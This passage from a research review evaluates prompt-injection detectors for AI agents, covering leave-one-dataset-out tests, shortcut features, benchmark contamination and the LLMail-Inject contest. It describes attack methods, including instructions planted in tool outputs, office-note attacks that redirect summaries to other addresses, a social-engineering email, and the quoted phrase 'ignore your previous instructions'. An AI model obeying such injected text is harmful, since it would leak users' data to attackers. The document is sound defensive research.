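| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

All four detectors look almost perfect in cross-validation, so it doesn't reveal that the Qwen detectors do much worse on new datasets. The AUROCs in the table give a gap of 16.9 points for the smallest model, which differs slightly from the gap the paper reports.

Official test sets were no better as a warning. Six of the datasets come with one, and the Llama detector scored 0.997 on these combined. The accuracy on each shows how much depends on having trained on the same source:

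| Dataset | Content | Official test set | LODO | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav | Mixed | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| Mosscap | All malicious | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| qualifire | Mixed | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| Enron emails | All benign | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| deepset | Mixed | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| safeguard | Mixed | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

The two columns use different samples from each dataset, and deepset's test set has only 116 prompts, so small gaps between the columns mean little. A gap of 15 points or more is too large to explain by sampling.

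### Why datasets with one class invite shortcuts

In Fomin's pool, six datasets are entirely malicious and five are entirely benign, counting a small password dataset as part of Mosscap. Every Mosscap example begins with the same instructions about guarding the password "LIGHTHOUSE". A detector that recognises these instructions classifies all 10,114 examples correctly without using the user's request. Likewise, an ordinary email can be classified as benign because it resembles the emails in the Enron collection.

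Based on the published dataset sizes and shares of malicious prompts, a detector that knew only which dataset each prompt came from would have an AUROC of about 0.97. That is even higher than the source-only result for Zavrak's pool, and higher than the LODO score of any of the four models. Fomin's classifier identified the dataset correctly 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing, so a prompt's source is easy to determine from the activations.

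The gap remains without the single-class datasets. Half of the examples in Jayavibhav are malicious, and it has the largest gap in the table. Fomin reports a weighted gap of 12.5 points across five mixed datasets, rising to 41.1 points with BIPIA, where 95% of examples are malicious. The second figure can't come from the main detector. Its accuracy on BIPIA under LODO was 63.1%, so its gap there is at most 36.9 points, too small to raise the weighted gap to 41.1. I would rely on the gaps for individual datasets instead.

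A mixed dataset can have shortcuts of its own. If its benign prompts came from one website and its attacks from another, the style of each website predicts the label. Balancing the classes doesn't remove this cue, because the style still differs between attacks and benign prompts within the dataset.

### Finding shortcuts and trying to remove them

Fomin used a sparse autoencoder to look for shortcuts. The autoencoder converts a model's activations into a long list of features, most of which are zero for any one prompt. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one concept, such as role-play or email formatting. A logistic regression then gives each feature a coefficient.

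The retention of feature j measures how far its coefficient depends on a single dataset:

rⱼ = minᵢ (wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ)

Here wⱼ is a feature's coefficient when all datasets are in training, and wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ is its coefficient when dataset i is left out. If a coefficient of 2.0 stays near 2.0 when most datasets are left out one at a time, but drops to 0.06 when one particular dataset is left out, its retention is 0.03. Fomin found a feature with this retention when the jayavibhav dataset was left out.

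Fomin calls a feature a shortcut if its retention is below 0.5. By this rule, 14 of the 50 features with the largest coefficients are shortcuts on Llama, and 22 of 50 on Gemma. The share depends heavily on the cut-off. On Llama, it is 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 and 56% with 0.7. A feature with low retention may still be relevant to attacks. If only one dataset contains a certain kind of attack, a sensible feature for detecting it will lose its coefficient when that dataset is left out.

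Six of the 14 Llama shortcuts fire much more often on malicious prompts than on benign ones. A researcher who compared only these rates would have mistaken them for good attack features.

When Fomin removed all 14 of the identified shortcut features, the average AUROC over the mixed datasets fell from 0.867 to 0.866. Other features seem to carry the same information. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that the identified shortcuts cause the gap, and the experiment is no evidence that deleting a short list of suspicious features will make a detector generalise.

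Fomin also tried seven remedies, six on Llama and the last on Gemma. The changes appear to be in accuracy under LODO:

| Remedy | Change (points) |
|---|---|
| Train the detector so that a second classifier can't identify the dataset | +0.4 |
| Remove the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Give examples from larger datasets less weight, in proportion to size | −1.0 |
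| The same, in proportion to the square root of size | −0.5 |
| Balance the categories of attack | −0.8 |
| Balance the classes within each dataset | 0.0 |
| Set the 22 shortcut features to zero | +0.7 |

None of the methods comes close to closing the gap, although Fomin did not tune them exhaustively. The averages also combine large gains and large losses. Removing the 16 directions raised accuracy by 21.4 points on LLMail, a collection of injected emails, and lowered it by 34.4 points on InjecAgent.

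Removing 16 random directions made almost no difference, so the directions that identify datasets must also help to detect attacks. This isn't surprising, because 11 of the 17 datasets in the pool have only one class. Telling the datasets apart is therefore largely the same problem as telling attacks from benign prompts, and an algorithm has little information for separating the two. Collecting benign examples for the attack-only sources seems more promising to me than another training method, but Fomin's experiments don't test that.

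### What a LODO score depends on

The held-out dataset may closely resemble one in the training data. Fomin tested this by holding out whole categories of attack. Accuracy on two collections of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, was 71.1% when only one was missing from training and 44.6% when both were. A LODO score can therefore be too high if several datasets share a method or an author.

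Exact duplicates have a similar effect. When a dataset is held out, copies of its examples in other datasets stay in the training data, so LODO does not eliminate all the leakage from duplicates, although Fomin writes that it does. The builder has to remove these copies first. They are all benign in Fomin's pool, so removing them would probably lower the LODO score a little and widen the gap, as Fomin also expects.

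Thresholds don't carry over well between sources. The threshold with the best F1 ranged from 0.01 for BIPIA and deepset to 0.73 for jayavibhav. An operator can't find the best threshold for a source without labelled examples from it, so a LODO test should set the threshold on the training sources and report the resulting recall and false-positive rate. The shifts also affect the pooled AUROC of 0.912, which compares scores from 17 separately trained detectors, so some of the gap may come from differences in score scale rather than poor ranking within each dataset. Within single mixed datasets, the AUROC under LODO ranged from 0.655 for BIPIA to 0.994 for safeguard.

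AUROC is undefined when the held-out dataset has only one class. Accuracy on an attack-only dataset is the same as recall, which a detector can maximise by flagging everything. For example, under LODO, the Llama detector caught 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent and the smallest Qwen detector caught none. Without benign tool sessions in the pool, we can't tell whether the Llama detector recognises the injections or flags any text that contains tool calls.

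The average also depends on which datasets are included. Fomin's accuracies range from 42.8% on HarmBench to 99.6% on Dolly, a set of ordinary instructions. Adding more sets like Dolly would raise the average without improving the detector. And if a researcher uses LODO scores to choose the detector, as Fomin did when selecting the layer for some models, the held-out datasets are no longer entirely unseen. A stricter procedure would hold out a second source for such choices.

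LODO is still fast enough for routine use with small detectors, since each fold of Fomin's logistic regression takes minutes. *Gate AI* (2026), an evaluation report for a security product, describes a LODO test run for every release, along with a random-label test, in which the developer shuffles the training labels and checks that the detector does no better than chance. If it does better, information from the test data is leaking into training. A vendor's evaluation of its own product needs independent confirmation, but other developers can easily copy both checks.

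### Held-out sources with agent sessions

Jiao and Anderson ran this kind of test on six benchmarks of agent sessions, 9,487 sessions in all. Their detector, TACIT, feeds a finished session to a separate language model and classifies the model's internal states. In one experiment they trained on parts of all six benchmarks and tested on the rest. In the other they trained on five and tested on the sixth. The macro F1 scores of their best version on Qwen3-4B were:

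| Benchmark | Trained on all six | Benchmark held out | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Judge | 97.0 | 89.4 | 7.6 |
| TraceSafe | 86.5 | 48.3 | 38.2 |
| ATBench | 94.5 | 58.7 | 35.8 |
| ASSEBench | 89.8 | 84.3 | 5.5 |
| OpenAgentSafety | 72.7 | 57.3 | 15.4 |
| AgentDojo | 76.9 | 56.2 | 20.7 |
| Average | 86.2 | 65.7 | 20.5 |

The test sets differ between the columns because the second experiment uses every session of the held-out benchmark. This difference explains little of the average drop, since the released guard model AgentDoG-4B, which Jiao and Anderson did not retrain, averaged 62.3 on the first test sets and 61.1 on the second.

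TACIT's average macro F1 of 65.7 is still above AgentDoG's 61.1, which Jiao and Anderson emphasise as evidence that TACIT transfers. But random guessing gives a macro F1 of about 50 on a balanced benchmark, so TACIT does no better than chance on TraceSafe and only slightly better on ATBench. Macro F1 also depends on the chosen threshold, so TACIT may rank sessions better than these scores reflect. An AUROC for each held-out benchmark would show whether it does.

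These drops occurred even though training gave both classes of every benchmark equal weight, so knowing a source's attack rate couldn't help the detector. On ATBench, it must have learned differences between safe and unsafe sessions that mostly don't apply elsewhere, perhaps traces of how the generator writes each kind.

The low score on TraceSafe reflects a new definition of danger as well as a new source. In 630 of its 1,080 unsafe sessions, the problem is a mismatch between an action and the tool's interface, for example a tool description that no longer explains its parameters. A detector can hardly learn to recognize this from the other five benchmarks, which have few such cases and mostly define danger differently.

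Abbasi and colleagues tested a single pair of benchmarks and added a control. They trained detectors on AgentDrift and tested them on recorded AgentDojo runs. They then trained the same kinds of detector within AgentDojo, using other user tasks, to find out whether the features could work there at all:

| What the detector reads | AUROC, trained on AgentDrift | AUROC, trained within AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|
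| General behaviour | 0.482 | 0.741 |
| Behaviour and tool counts | 0.473 | 0.797 |
| Sequence of tools and behaviour | 0.513 | 0.840 |
| Embeddings of each step | 0.481 | 0.956 |
| Word frequencies | 0.520 | 0.996 |

None of the detectors trained on AgentDrift beat chance on AgentDojo. Without the control, these low scores could mean that the features contain no useful information about AgentDojo. That is partly true for the general-behaviour detector, which is fairly weak even when trained on AgentDojo. The word-frequency detector's score of 0.996 comes mainly from AgentDojo's fixed attack strings, so it overstates how well a transferable detector could do.

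The treatment of failed attacks also changes the result. When Abbasi and colleagues added 4,987 failed attack runs as negatives, the transfer score of the unchanged sequence detector rose from 0.513 to 0.645. The detector scored these runs lower than ordinary benign ones, possibly because failed attacks are also labeled as negatives in AgentDrift's training data.

The losses of 26 to 48 points are larger than Fomin's, but the two studies measure different things. Fomin's detectors train on 16 other datasets, while Abbasi's train on one synthetic benchmark. Only 7 of AgentDojo's 67 tools occur in AgentDrift, and the benchmarks also differ in their attacks, their labels and whether a real agent ran. Abbasi and colleagues say they can't tell from their design which difference causes the losses. Released detectors also have transfer problems, and Liu found that their rankings change from one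 benchmark to another.

### A LODO test of Zavrak's pool

Zavrak did not hold out a source, but the data and code are public. The test would have three folds:

| Held-out source | Training data (benign / attacked) | Test data (benign / attacked) | Possible measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAS-Eval | 1,334 / 497 | 605 / 3,797 | AUROC, recall, FPR |
| ATBench | 1,437 / 3,797 | 502 / 497 | AUROC, recall, FPR |
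| mcpbench | 1,107 / 4,294 | 832 / 0 | FPR only |

Zavrak's results provide the control for the first two folds. A detector trained on ATBench and mcpbench could be compared with the 0.917 that GraphSAGE reached on unseen RAS-Eval tasks, and one trained on RAS-Eval and mcpbench with the 0.762 on ATBench. It would also help to report ATBench recall separately for sessions with injections, since RAS-Eval contains no examples of an agent going wrong by itself.

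Both folds should be run with and without mcpbench in the training data. If leaving it out improves the score on the held-out source, the extra benign sessions hurt more than they helped. Two AUROCs would still be weak evidence for predicting performance on a fourth source.

The mcpbench fold has no attacks, so we can't compute recall or AUROC on it. We can still use it to measure how often a detector raises false alarms on an unfamiliar agent framework, provided that the threshold comes from RAS-Eval and ATBench. With 832 sessions, the estimate would be reasonably precise. But a detector that flags nothing would get a perfect result. For example, the word-frequency detector of Abbasi and colleagues flagged no AgentDojo runs, benign or compromised, at the threshold from its AgentDrift training data. Measuring detection on mcpbench would require planting attacks in its tasks and running the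 same agents again.

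## Testing released detectors on the outputs agents read

Retraining a detector with one dataset held out requires its training data and code. An operator who downloads a finished detector usually has neither, but can still audit it by running it as its documentation describes on new test data, in the form an agent receives, and by checking any published training data for overlap with the benchmarks.

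In October 2026, Liu tested fifteen downloadable detectors and two LLM judges on the outputs agents read, to see whether a detector's score on a public benchmark predicts what it does inside an agent. People often choose detectors by these scores. In 2025, for example, Mozilla.ai compared nine open guardrails on BIPIA's email and table tasks and concluded that one of them, PIGuard, detects indirect injection effectively.

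### Replay and differential labelling

Liu's replay needs no agent, because AgentDojo comes with the correct sequence of tool calls for each user task. It has five steps:

1. Execute the correct calls in the clean environment, without a language model, and record each output exactly as AgentDojo formats it for the agent.
2. Plant an attack in every place an attacker could write to, such as the description of a calendar event.
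3. Execute the same calls again.
4. Compare each output with its clean counterpart. Label it injected if the two differ and benign if they are identical.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with other attack wordings.

The clean run produced 339 benign outputs. Runs with three attack wordings produced 432 injected and 585 benign outputs, and runs with five further wordings produced 720 injected and 975 benign outputs.

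Liu first tried searching each output for the exact planted text, but this missed instructions that the agent could still read. AgentDojo converts outputs to YAML, a text format for structured records, which can move the line break in an instruction that the attacker wrote over two lines.

The search wrongly labelled every output containing AgentDojo's multi-line "important instructions" attack as benign. That attack wording accounts for 144 of the 432 injected outputs, so a perfect detector would have appeared to raise 144 false alarms on 729 "benign" outputs, a false-positive rate of 20%.

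Differential labelling requires that the attack be the only difference between the two runs. If a live tool returns the current time or a random identifier, its outputs would always differ between runs and look injected, so an operator who replays real tools has to freeze or mask such values. A replay of correct calls also leaves out the outputs an agent gets when it makes an incorrect call.

Liu repeated the procedure on τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a retailer and an airline and returns outputs in a different format, JSON. Its 675 tasks gave 1,533 benign outputs. τ-bench has no places for an attacker to write, so Liu created 584 injected outputs by adding InjecAgent's instructions to product names, which a seller could control on a real marketplace. Liu chose both the attacks and their location, and acknowledges that placing the attacks in reviews or seller messages could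 favour different detectors.

### Fifteen detectors on three benchmarks

The table shows eight of the detectors and both judges. Detection is at 1% FPR, while the false-positive rates are at each detector's default threshold:

| Detector | Detection, AgentDojo | Detection, τ-bench | Detection, BIPIA | FPR, AgentDojo | FPR, τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% | 0.0% | 0.7% |
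| Wolf Defender | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Prismor | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% | 6.5% | 46.2% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (22M) | 60.9% | 60.8% | 31.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Sheltron | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% | 10.6% | 4.4% |
| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% | 29.5% | 11.0% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% | 30.1% | 66.9% |
| Judge (Qwen2.5-7B) | 57.4% | 54.3% | 14.9% | – | 4.4% |
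| Judge (Llama-3.1-8B) | 55.3% | 78.3% | 8.3% | – | 5.4% |

PIGuard ranks first of the fifteen detectors on BIPIA but thirteenth on AgentDojo. It can partly distinguish AgentDojo's attacks from benign outputs, with an AUROC of 0.83. At its default threshold, it catches 73.1% of the attacks but also flags 20.0% of the benign outputs. Some benign outputs score as high as almost any attack, so a threshold high enough to avoid flagging them misses nearly all the attacks.

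The benchmarks also contain different attacks. AgentDojo's attacks are all meant to trigger actions, such as sending money, while some of BIPIA's are instructions to do an unrelated, harmless task. A good AgentDojo score is little evidence of how well a detector catches these harmless-task attacks. PIGuard catches 93% of them, Prompt Guard 1 catches 39%, and no other approach catches more than 20%.

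The judges are general-purpose models. Liu asked them whether a tool output tries to make the assistant do something the user hadn't requested. They do fairly well on the agent benchmarks without special training. Both are small, and Liu tried only one prompt, so a stronger model might do better. But a larger model can still raise false alarms. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra flagged between 13.8% and 15.1% of benign pages in *BrowseSafe++*, a benchmark of web pages from the browser company Perplexity.

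Liu measures the agreement between two benchmarks with Kendall's τ, a rank correlation unrelated to τ-bench. For every pair of detectors, it checks whether the same one does better on both benchmarks:

τ = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) / all pairs

A value of 1 means identical rankings, 0 means no relation, and −1 means reversed rankings. Fifteen detectors make 105 pairs, so the number of agreeing pairs follows roughly from τ if we ignore ties:

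| Rankings compared | τ | Agreeing pairs, of 105 | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection on BIPIA and AgentDojo | 0.01 | 53 | 1.00 |
| Detection on AgentDojo and τ-bench | 0.28 | 67 | 0.17 |
| Detection on BIPIA and τ-bench | 0.31 | 69 | 0.11 |
| FPR on AgentDojo and τ-bench | 0.67 | 88 | 0.001 |

None of the detection correlations is statistically significant, but that doesn't show that they are zero. With only fifteen detectors, τ has to be about 0.4 to reach significance, so the two agent benchmarks may well agree to some extent. Horizon-Labs ranks first on both. But the correlation is too weak for choosing between two particular detectors.

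False-positive rates are more consistent, with exceptions. Prismor's rises from 6.5% on AgentDojo to 46.2% on τ-bench, and Prompt Guard 1's falls from 31.9% to 4.8%. Ordinary prose is a poor substitute for tool outputs for measuring them. ProtectAI v2 raises false alarms on 30.1% of AgentDojo's outputs, but on only 1.2% of emails and 0.5% of web pages.

### The benign outputs behind the 1% threshold

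Liu's 1% threshold comes from the test data itself, and on AgentDojo it also depends on few examples. An output counts as benign only if it is identical to its clean counterpart, and each of the three wordings leaves the same 195 outputs unchanged. The 585 benign outputs are therefore three copies of 195. One percent of 585 is about six, so the threshold depends on only one or two distinct outputs.

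The false-positive rates Liu reports fit this explanation, because each of the four methods with detailed results has the same rate with the three original wordings as with the five additional ones. The small number of distinct outputs also helps explain why the Llama judge's 95% interval is so wide, from 26.6% to 75.2%. Even this interval may be too narrow if the resampling treated the copies as independent. PIGuard's interval on AgentDojo is 0.0% to 4.4%, so this uncertainty cannot explain its fall from 95.1% on BIPIA.

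The 195 outputs are also an easier sample than they should be, because they include only outputs such as the confirmation that a password has changed, which never contain an attacker's text. The other 144 contain emails, events and similar material, and they appear in the detection test only with an attack in them. PIGuard flags 100 of the 339 outputs when all of them are clean. Only 39 of those are among the 195, so it flags 61 of the other 144 (42%).

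A detector could therefore get some credit on AgentDojo for recognising outputs that contain other people's writing. Using all 339 clean outputs as the benign examples would fix this, and Liu has released the scores needed to do this. The τ-bench test already includes the clean version of every attacked product lookup. Chen and colleagues pair each of their 38,675 attacked web pages with a copy that differs only in the injection.

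### From flagged outputs to blocked tasks

In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to change a password and pay a bill. The password tool returns the message "Password updated.", and PIGuard gives it the highest possible score, 1.00. If the operator stops the task at every alarm, the bill remains unpaid.

Liu counts a task as blocked if the detector flags at least one of its benign outputs. At their default thresholds, the detectors would block these shares of AgentDojo's tasks:

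| Detector | Benign outputs flagged | Tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| JasperLS | 78.5% | 97.9% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% |
| Sheltron | 10.6% | 28.9% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 2.1% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% |

AgentDojo's tasks have 3.5 outputs on average. If PIGuard's false alarms were independent, it would block about 70% of tasks. The actual share is lower, probably because the alarms tend to occur in the same tasks. An operator should count blocked tasks instead of estimating the number from the false alarm rate per output.

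A blocked task in Liu's sense may still succeed if the operator drops the flagged output and lets the agent continue. The password has changed even if the agent never receives the confirmation. Tests with live agents and no attack give some idea of the difference. In *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026), a DeBERTa-based detector reduced the share of AgentDojo tasks completed by three models:

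| Agent's model | Without detector | With detector | Completed tasks lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| qwen3-32b | 83.5% | 37.1% | 56% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.9% | 39.2% | 37% |
| llama-3.1-70b | 49.5% | 34.0% | 31% |

The detector is probably ProtectAI v2, which AgentDojo includes as a ready-made defence. If so, Liu's figure of 69.1% overstates the loss for all three agents, although the loss is still large. For Prompt Guard 2, the replay and the live test give very similar results. *LlamaFirewall* (2025) reports that the 86M version lowered task completion on AgentDojo from 47.7% to 47.0%, a relative loss of 1.5%.

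### Searching the training data

Only PIGuard and Horizon-Labs publish enough for Liu to audit their training data. For PIGuard, Liu ignored differences in spacing and capital letters and searched for the first 80 characters of every BIPIA attack and the first 120 characters of every clean BIPIA text:

| BIPIA material | Found in PIGuard's training data |
|---|---|
| Text attacks, training half | 65 of 75 |
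| Code attacks, training half | 6 of 50 |
| All attacks, test half | 0 of 125 |
| Clean emails | 31% |
| Clean code answers | 22% |
| Clean tables | 0.3% |

BIPIA is split into a training half and a test half, and PIGuard's developers seem to have taken attacks only from the training half, which is not unusual. Liu's 95.1% uses only the test half, and including both halves raises it only to 97.9%. But the same generator produced both halves, and Liu inserted both into the same kinds of text. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026), a taxonomy of such problems, notes that overlap checks miss a shared template because "the unit of leakage is the distribution, not the item".

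The clean emails may also have helped PIGuard, which had trained on almost a third of them. Detection on the remaining emails would show whether this matters, but Liu doesn't report it separately.

A search for exact copies finds only part of the overlap. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) compared its 464,092 training rows with the benchmarks it reports and found an overlap of 27.1% for a Russian set of prompt injections, but only 0.07% for an English translation of the same original items. Someone relying on this search would have treated the English set as unseen, although a multilingual detector may have learned its contents from the Russian text.

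If a detector's training data are secret, an auditor can only infer memorisation. *GuardNet* (2026) infers it for ProtectAI v2 from an F1 of 1.000 on a test set that overlaps with public data and 0.000 on 200 examples from JBB-Behaviors. This evidence is weak because JBB-Behaviors comes from a jailbreak benchmark, while ProtectAI v2 detects prompt injections and might fail on jailbreaks whether or not it had memorised anything.

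LLM judges need a different check, because nobody can search all their training data. Liu's Llama judge was trained on data up to December 2023, about six months before AgentDojo appeared, so it can't have memorised AgentDojo's attacks. An auditor can test a model with a later cut-off by giving it the beginning of a benchmark text and comparing its continuation with the original. In *PromptArmor* (2025), GPT-4.1's continuations were close to the original for 3.5% of AgentDojo samples. That makes word-for-word memorisation unlikely, but the model could still be familiar with AgentDojo's usual wording.

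### Familiar attacks in unfamiliar text

PIGuard's training data also contain 53 of InjecAgent's 62 attack instructions, each as a short prompt joined to a generic task sentence rather than inside a tool response. This let Liu compare attacks PIGuard had trained on with attacks it had not, using the same τ-bench product names. PIGuard caught 52.1% of outputs containing the 53 attacks from its training data and 55.8% of outputs containing the other nine.

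Liu concludes that knowing the attack string doesn't help when the text around it is new, but nine attacks are a small sample. If PIGuard either always catches an attack or always misses it, the 55.8% has a standard error of about 17 percentage points, so a fairly large benefit from knowing the attack could go unnoticed. The nine may also be easier than the rest.

Horizon-Labs is a detector trained on public datasets of injections in documents and tool responses. Liu searched the five sources that contain such injections and found none of the attack strings from BIPIA, AgentDojo or InjecAgent. Horizon-Labs is still the best detector on both agent benchmarks, which Liu attributes to the form of its training inputs.

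The explanation is plausible, but Horizon-Labs is also newer than PIGuard and has a different architecture, a longer input limit and different training data. A direct test would be to train two copies of the same model on the same attack strings, one with the strings as short prompts and the other with them inside tool outputs.

Changing the format of the test inputs clearly affects false alarms. Removing the YAML field names from AgentDojo's outputs lowered PIGuard's false-positive rate from 20.0% to 6.7%, while detection at the same threshold stayed about the same (73.1% and 74.3%). Sheltron accepts a label for the source of a text, and its false-positive rate on τ-bench's outputs fell from 85.6% to 4.4% when Liu labeled them as tool results instead of "other". An operator can make such changes with almost no effort.

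They helped detection much less at 1% FPR. Without the field names, PIGuard caught 3.0% of AgentDojo's injections instead of 2.1%. Sheltron caught fewer of AgentDojo's injections with the correct source label (20.1%) than with the generic one (30.3%).

Chen and colleagues tested detectors on the same web pages as HTML, Markdown and accessibility trees, which are simplified descriptions of a page's elements. Their detector flagged 1.35% of benign pages in HTML and 7.40% in Markdown, although they trained it on all three formats. GPT-OSS 20B caught 73.7% of attacks in its best format, and 87.7% when an alarm in any of the three formats counted as a detection. Operators should therefore test a detector in the exact format their agent reads.

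### WAInjectBench and attacks on web agents

*WAInjectBench* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on material from agents that use websites. It collected 991 malicious texts from existing attacks and 2,707 benign texts, with both sets made up of comments, messages, image captions and interface text. It also tested image detectors on screenshots and embedded pictures.

Unlike AgentDojo's attacks, 390 of these 991 attack texts contain no explicit instruction. One example is "The actual price is $2.00, not $23.50." The five text detectors missed nearly all of these 390. The best detector, a GPT-4o judge that follows the PromptArmor method, caught 27.7% of all attacks and flagged 0.1% of benign texts.

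Prompt Guard 2 caught 92 of the 991 attacks, or 9.3%. Of these, 62 were instances of a single attack, which adds a form field with a warning in capital letters that tells the agent what to type. The lack of explicit instructions in some attacks explains only part of the poor result, because Prompt Guard 2 also missed most of the attacks that had them, catching 75 of 601.

Some attacks are easier to detect in a screenshot than in text. GPT-4o flagged 75% of the screenshots with malicious pop-ups, while the five text detectors together caught 1.4% of the corresponding texts. A pop-up's text can be an ordinary request to click a button, but the pop-up itself is conspicuous on the page.

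WAInjectBench scores single pieces of text, and a page can contain many. The five text detectors together flagged 2.5% of benign comments and issue reports. If there were 6.7 of these per page and errors were independent, 15.5% of pages would have at least one false alarm. This rate is calculated rather than measured, and Liu's replay with PIGuard showed that such calculations can be too high.

### AgentRedBench and attacks that look like office notes

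In *AgentRedBench*, Dingeto and Leeney (2026) tested detectors on tool responses from simulated versions of Gmail, Salesforce, Jira and 21 other business services. Both authors work for StackOne, which made AgentRedGuard, one of the detectors they tested.

An LLM writes a new attack for each run and revises it if it fails. The attacks exploit gaps in the user's request. For example, a user asks the agent to update a customer's record and email a summary to the account owner. A note in the record says the company now sends account summaries to a different address, and the agent sends the summary there. The note contains no command to ignore earlier instructions and could be mistaken for an ordinary change of procedure.

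Dingeto and Leeney label a response as an attack only if it comes from the attacked service and has at least 120 characters of real content. Without this rule, between a quarter and half of the responses labeled as attacks would have been empty lists, error messages and bare confirmations, and a detector would have learned to flag those.

Their test set has 133 attacked and 110 benign responses. At the default threshold, the detectors flagged:

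| Detector | Attacked responses | Benign responses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 0 of 133 | 0 of 110 |
| Prompt Guard 2 (22M) | 0 of 133 | 0 of 110 |
| WildGuard | 2 of 133 | 0 of 110 |
| ProtectAI v2 | 13 of 133 | 15 of 110 |
| AgentRedGuard | 132 of 133 | 0 of 110 |

The comparison strongly favours AgentRedGuard. The attacked responses come from four services absent from its training data, but the same two Claude models wrote the attacks in training and testing. Dingeto and Leeney mention recurring surface features, such as audit-log markers and addresses at compliance-relay.io, which resemble the repeated audit address in AgentDrift. With attacks from two other models, AgentRedGuard's detection fell to 85.5% and 90.0%, which is still far better than the other detectors. Nobody outside StackOne seems to have tested it on another benchmark. The test scenarios are secret, to keep them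 out of training data, so outsiders have to ask the makers to run any new test.

The studies give very different impressions of Prompt Guard 2:

| Test data | Version | Attacks caught | Threshold used | Benign flagged at default threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 86M | 69.4% | 1% FPR | 0.6% |
| AgentDojo | 22M | 60.9% | 1% FPR | 0.0% |
| τ-bench | 86M | 57.9% | 1% FPR | 0.0% |
| τ-bench | 22M | 60.8% | 1% FPR | 0.0% |
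| WAInjectBench | 86M | 9.3% | default | 0.4% |
| AgentRedBench | 22M | 0.0% | default | 0.0% |

Liu, like Dingeto and Leeney, finds that Prompt Guard 2 rarely raises false alarms. Their disagreement about how many attacks it detects must come partly from the thresholds. At the default threshold, Prompt Guard 2 flags less than 1% of benign outputs. Liu's threshold, set to flag 1%, is therefore lower and catches at least as many attacks as the default. Dingeto and Leeney don't report results at a lower threshold, which might have caught some of the attacks missed in their test.

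The wording of the attacks probably matters more. AgentDojo's templates contain phrases addressed to the model, such as "ignore your previous instructions", while AgentRedBench's attacks avoid such phrases. Both benchmarks use tool responses, so the form of the input can't explain why the same detector catches 61% of attacks in one and none in the other. Liu's conclusion that input form determines where a detector works is incomplete. A detector for agents has to handle both the format of tool outputs and attacks that don't look like commands.

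### Adding the user's request

Giving a detector the user's request as a second input might make attacks like the note about a new address easier to recognise. Liu tried this with Sheltron, which accepts such an input although its documentation doesn't describe this use. Sheltron's AUROC on AgentDojo rose from 0.86 to 0.91, but its detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate fell from 20.1% to 9.0%, and its false-positive rate on τ-bench rose from 4.4% to 69.7%.

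Dingeto and Leeney trained a version of their detector on pairs of requests and responses. It caught every attack in the test set without a false alarm, so it looked better than the version that reads only the response. When they swapped the requests, the detector flagged 80% of benign responses paired with requests from attack scenarios, but only 60% of attacked responses paired with requests from benign scenarios. The detector had largely learned to recognize which set of scenarios a request came from.

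They retrained it on swapped pairs, with labels that depended only on the response. This removed the shortcut, but the detector then ignored the request altogether. The swap needs no new data, so anyone developing a two-input detector can run the same test. Liu's judges also receive the user's request, but Liu didn't run them without it, so it is unclear how much the request helps.

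## Evidence from contests, crowds and deployed systems

Unlike fixed test sets, contests include attackers who adapt when a detector catches them. Searches of live websites find injections that no researcher requested. Neither measures the share of sessions an operator should expect to be attacked, and the value of a detector's alarms depends heavily on that share.

### A contest against a defended email assistant

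In *LLMail-Inject*, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025) built a simulated email assistant and invited the public to attack it. Each participant wrote the subject and body of one email. A simulated user then sent the assistant a fixed request, such as summarising the ten latest emails. The participant's email had to make the assistant send the word "confirmation" to a given address without setting off a defence. At the hardest of the four levels, it had to make the assistant send a profit forecast from another email instead.

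One successful entry reads like a note from a stressed colleague who wants the confirmation sent straight away and promises pizza and beer in return, with nothing in it that looks like an attack on a computer system.

Participants knew which defence they faced and roughly how it worked. They couldn't read the assistant's replies, but they learned which parts of the goal each attempt had achieved, and they were not penalised for failed attempts. The first round ran from December 2024 to February 2025 and the second from March to April 2025. Across both rounds, 839 people made 461,640 submissions, which contained 208,095 different texts. For the second round, the organisers strengthened the defences and blocked close variants of earlier attacks.

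For every submission, software recorded whether the assistant had retrieved the email, whether a defence had flagged it, whether the assistant had called the email tool, and whether the address and content were correct. An LLM also labelled many of the texts as genuine attempts or not. Abdelnabi and colleagues checked 200 of these labels by hand and agreed with 198.

The outcomes of the first round show why the choice of subset matters:

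| | Submissions | Assistant called the tool | Address and content correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not flagged by the defence | 180,000 | 7,200 (4.0%) | 3,000 (1.7%) |
| Flagged by the defence | 183,000 | 34,000 (18.6%) | 21,400 (11.7%) |

Abdelnabi and colleagues interpret the difference as a trade-off between avoiding detection and achieving the goal. The unflagged submissions probably also include harmless texts that participants sent to test the system, which may explain some of the difference.

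A benchmark containing only attacks that got past the defences would be biased against those defences. For example, a classifier would have zero recall on the attacks it had missed. A fairer benchmark would use the roughly 29,000 different texts that triggered the tool, whether or not a defence flagged them.

### Recall on the contest's attacks

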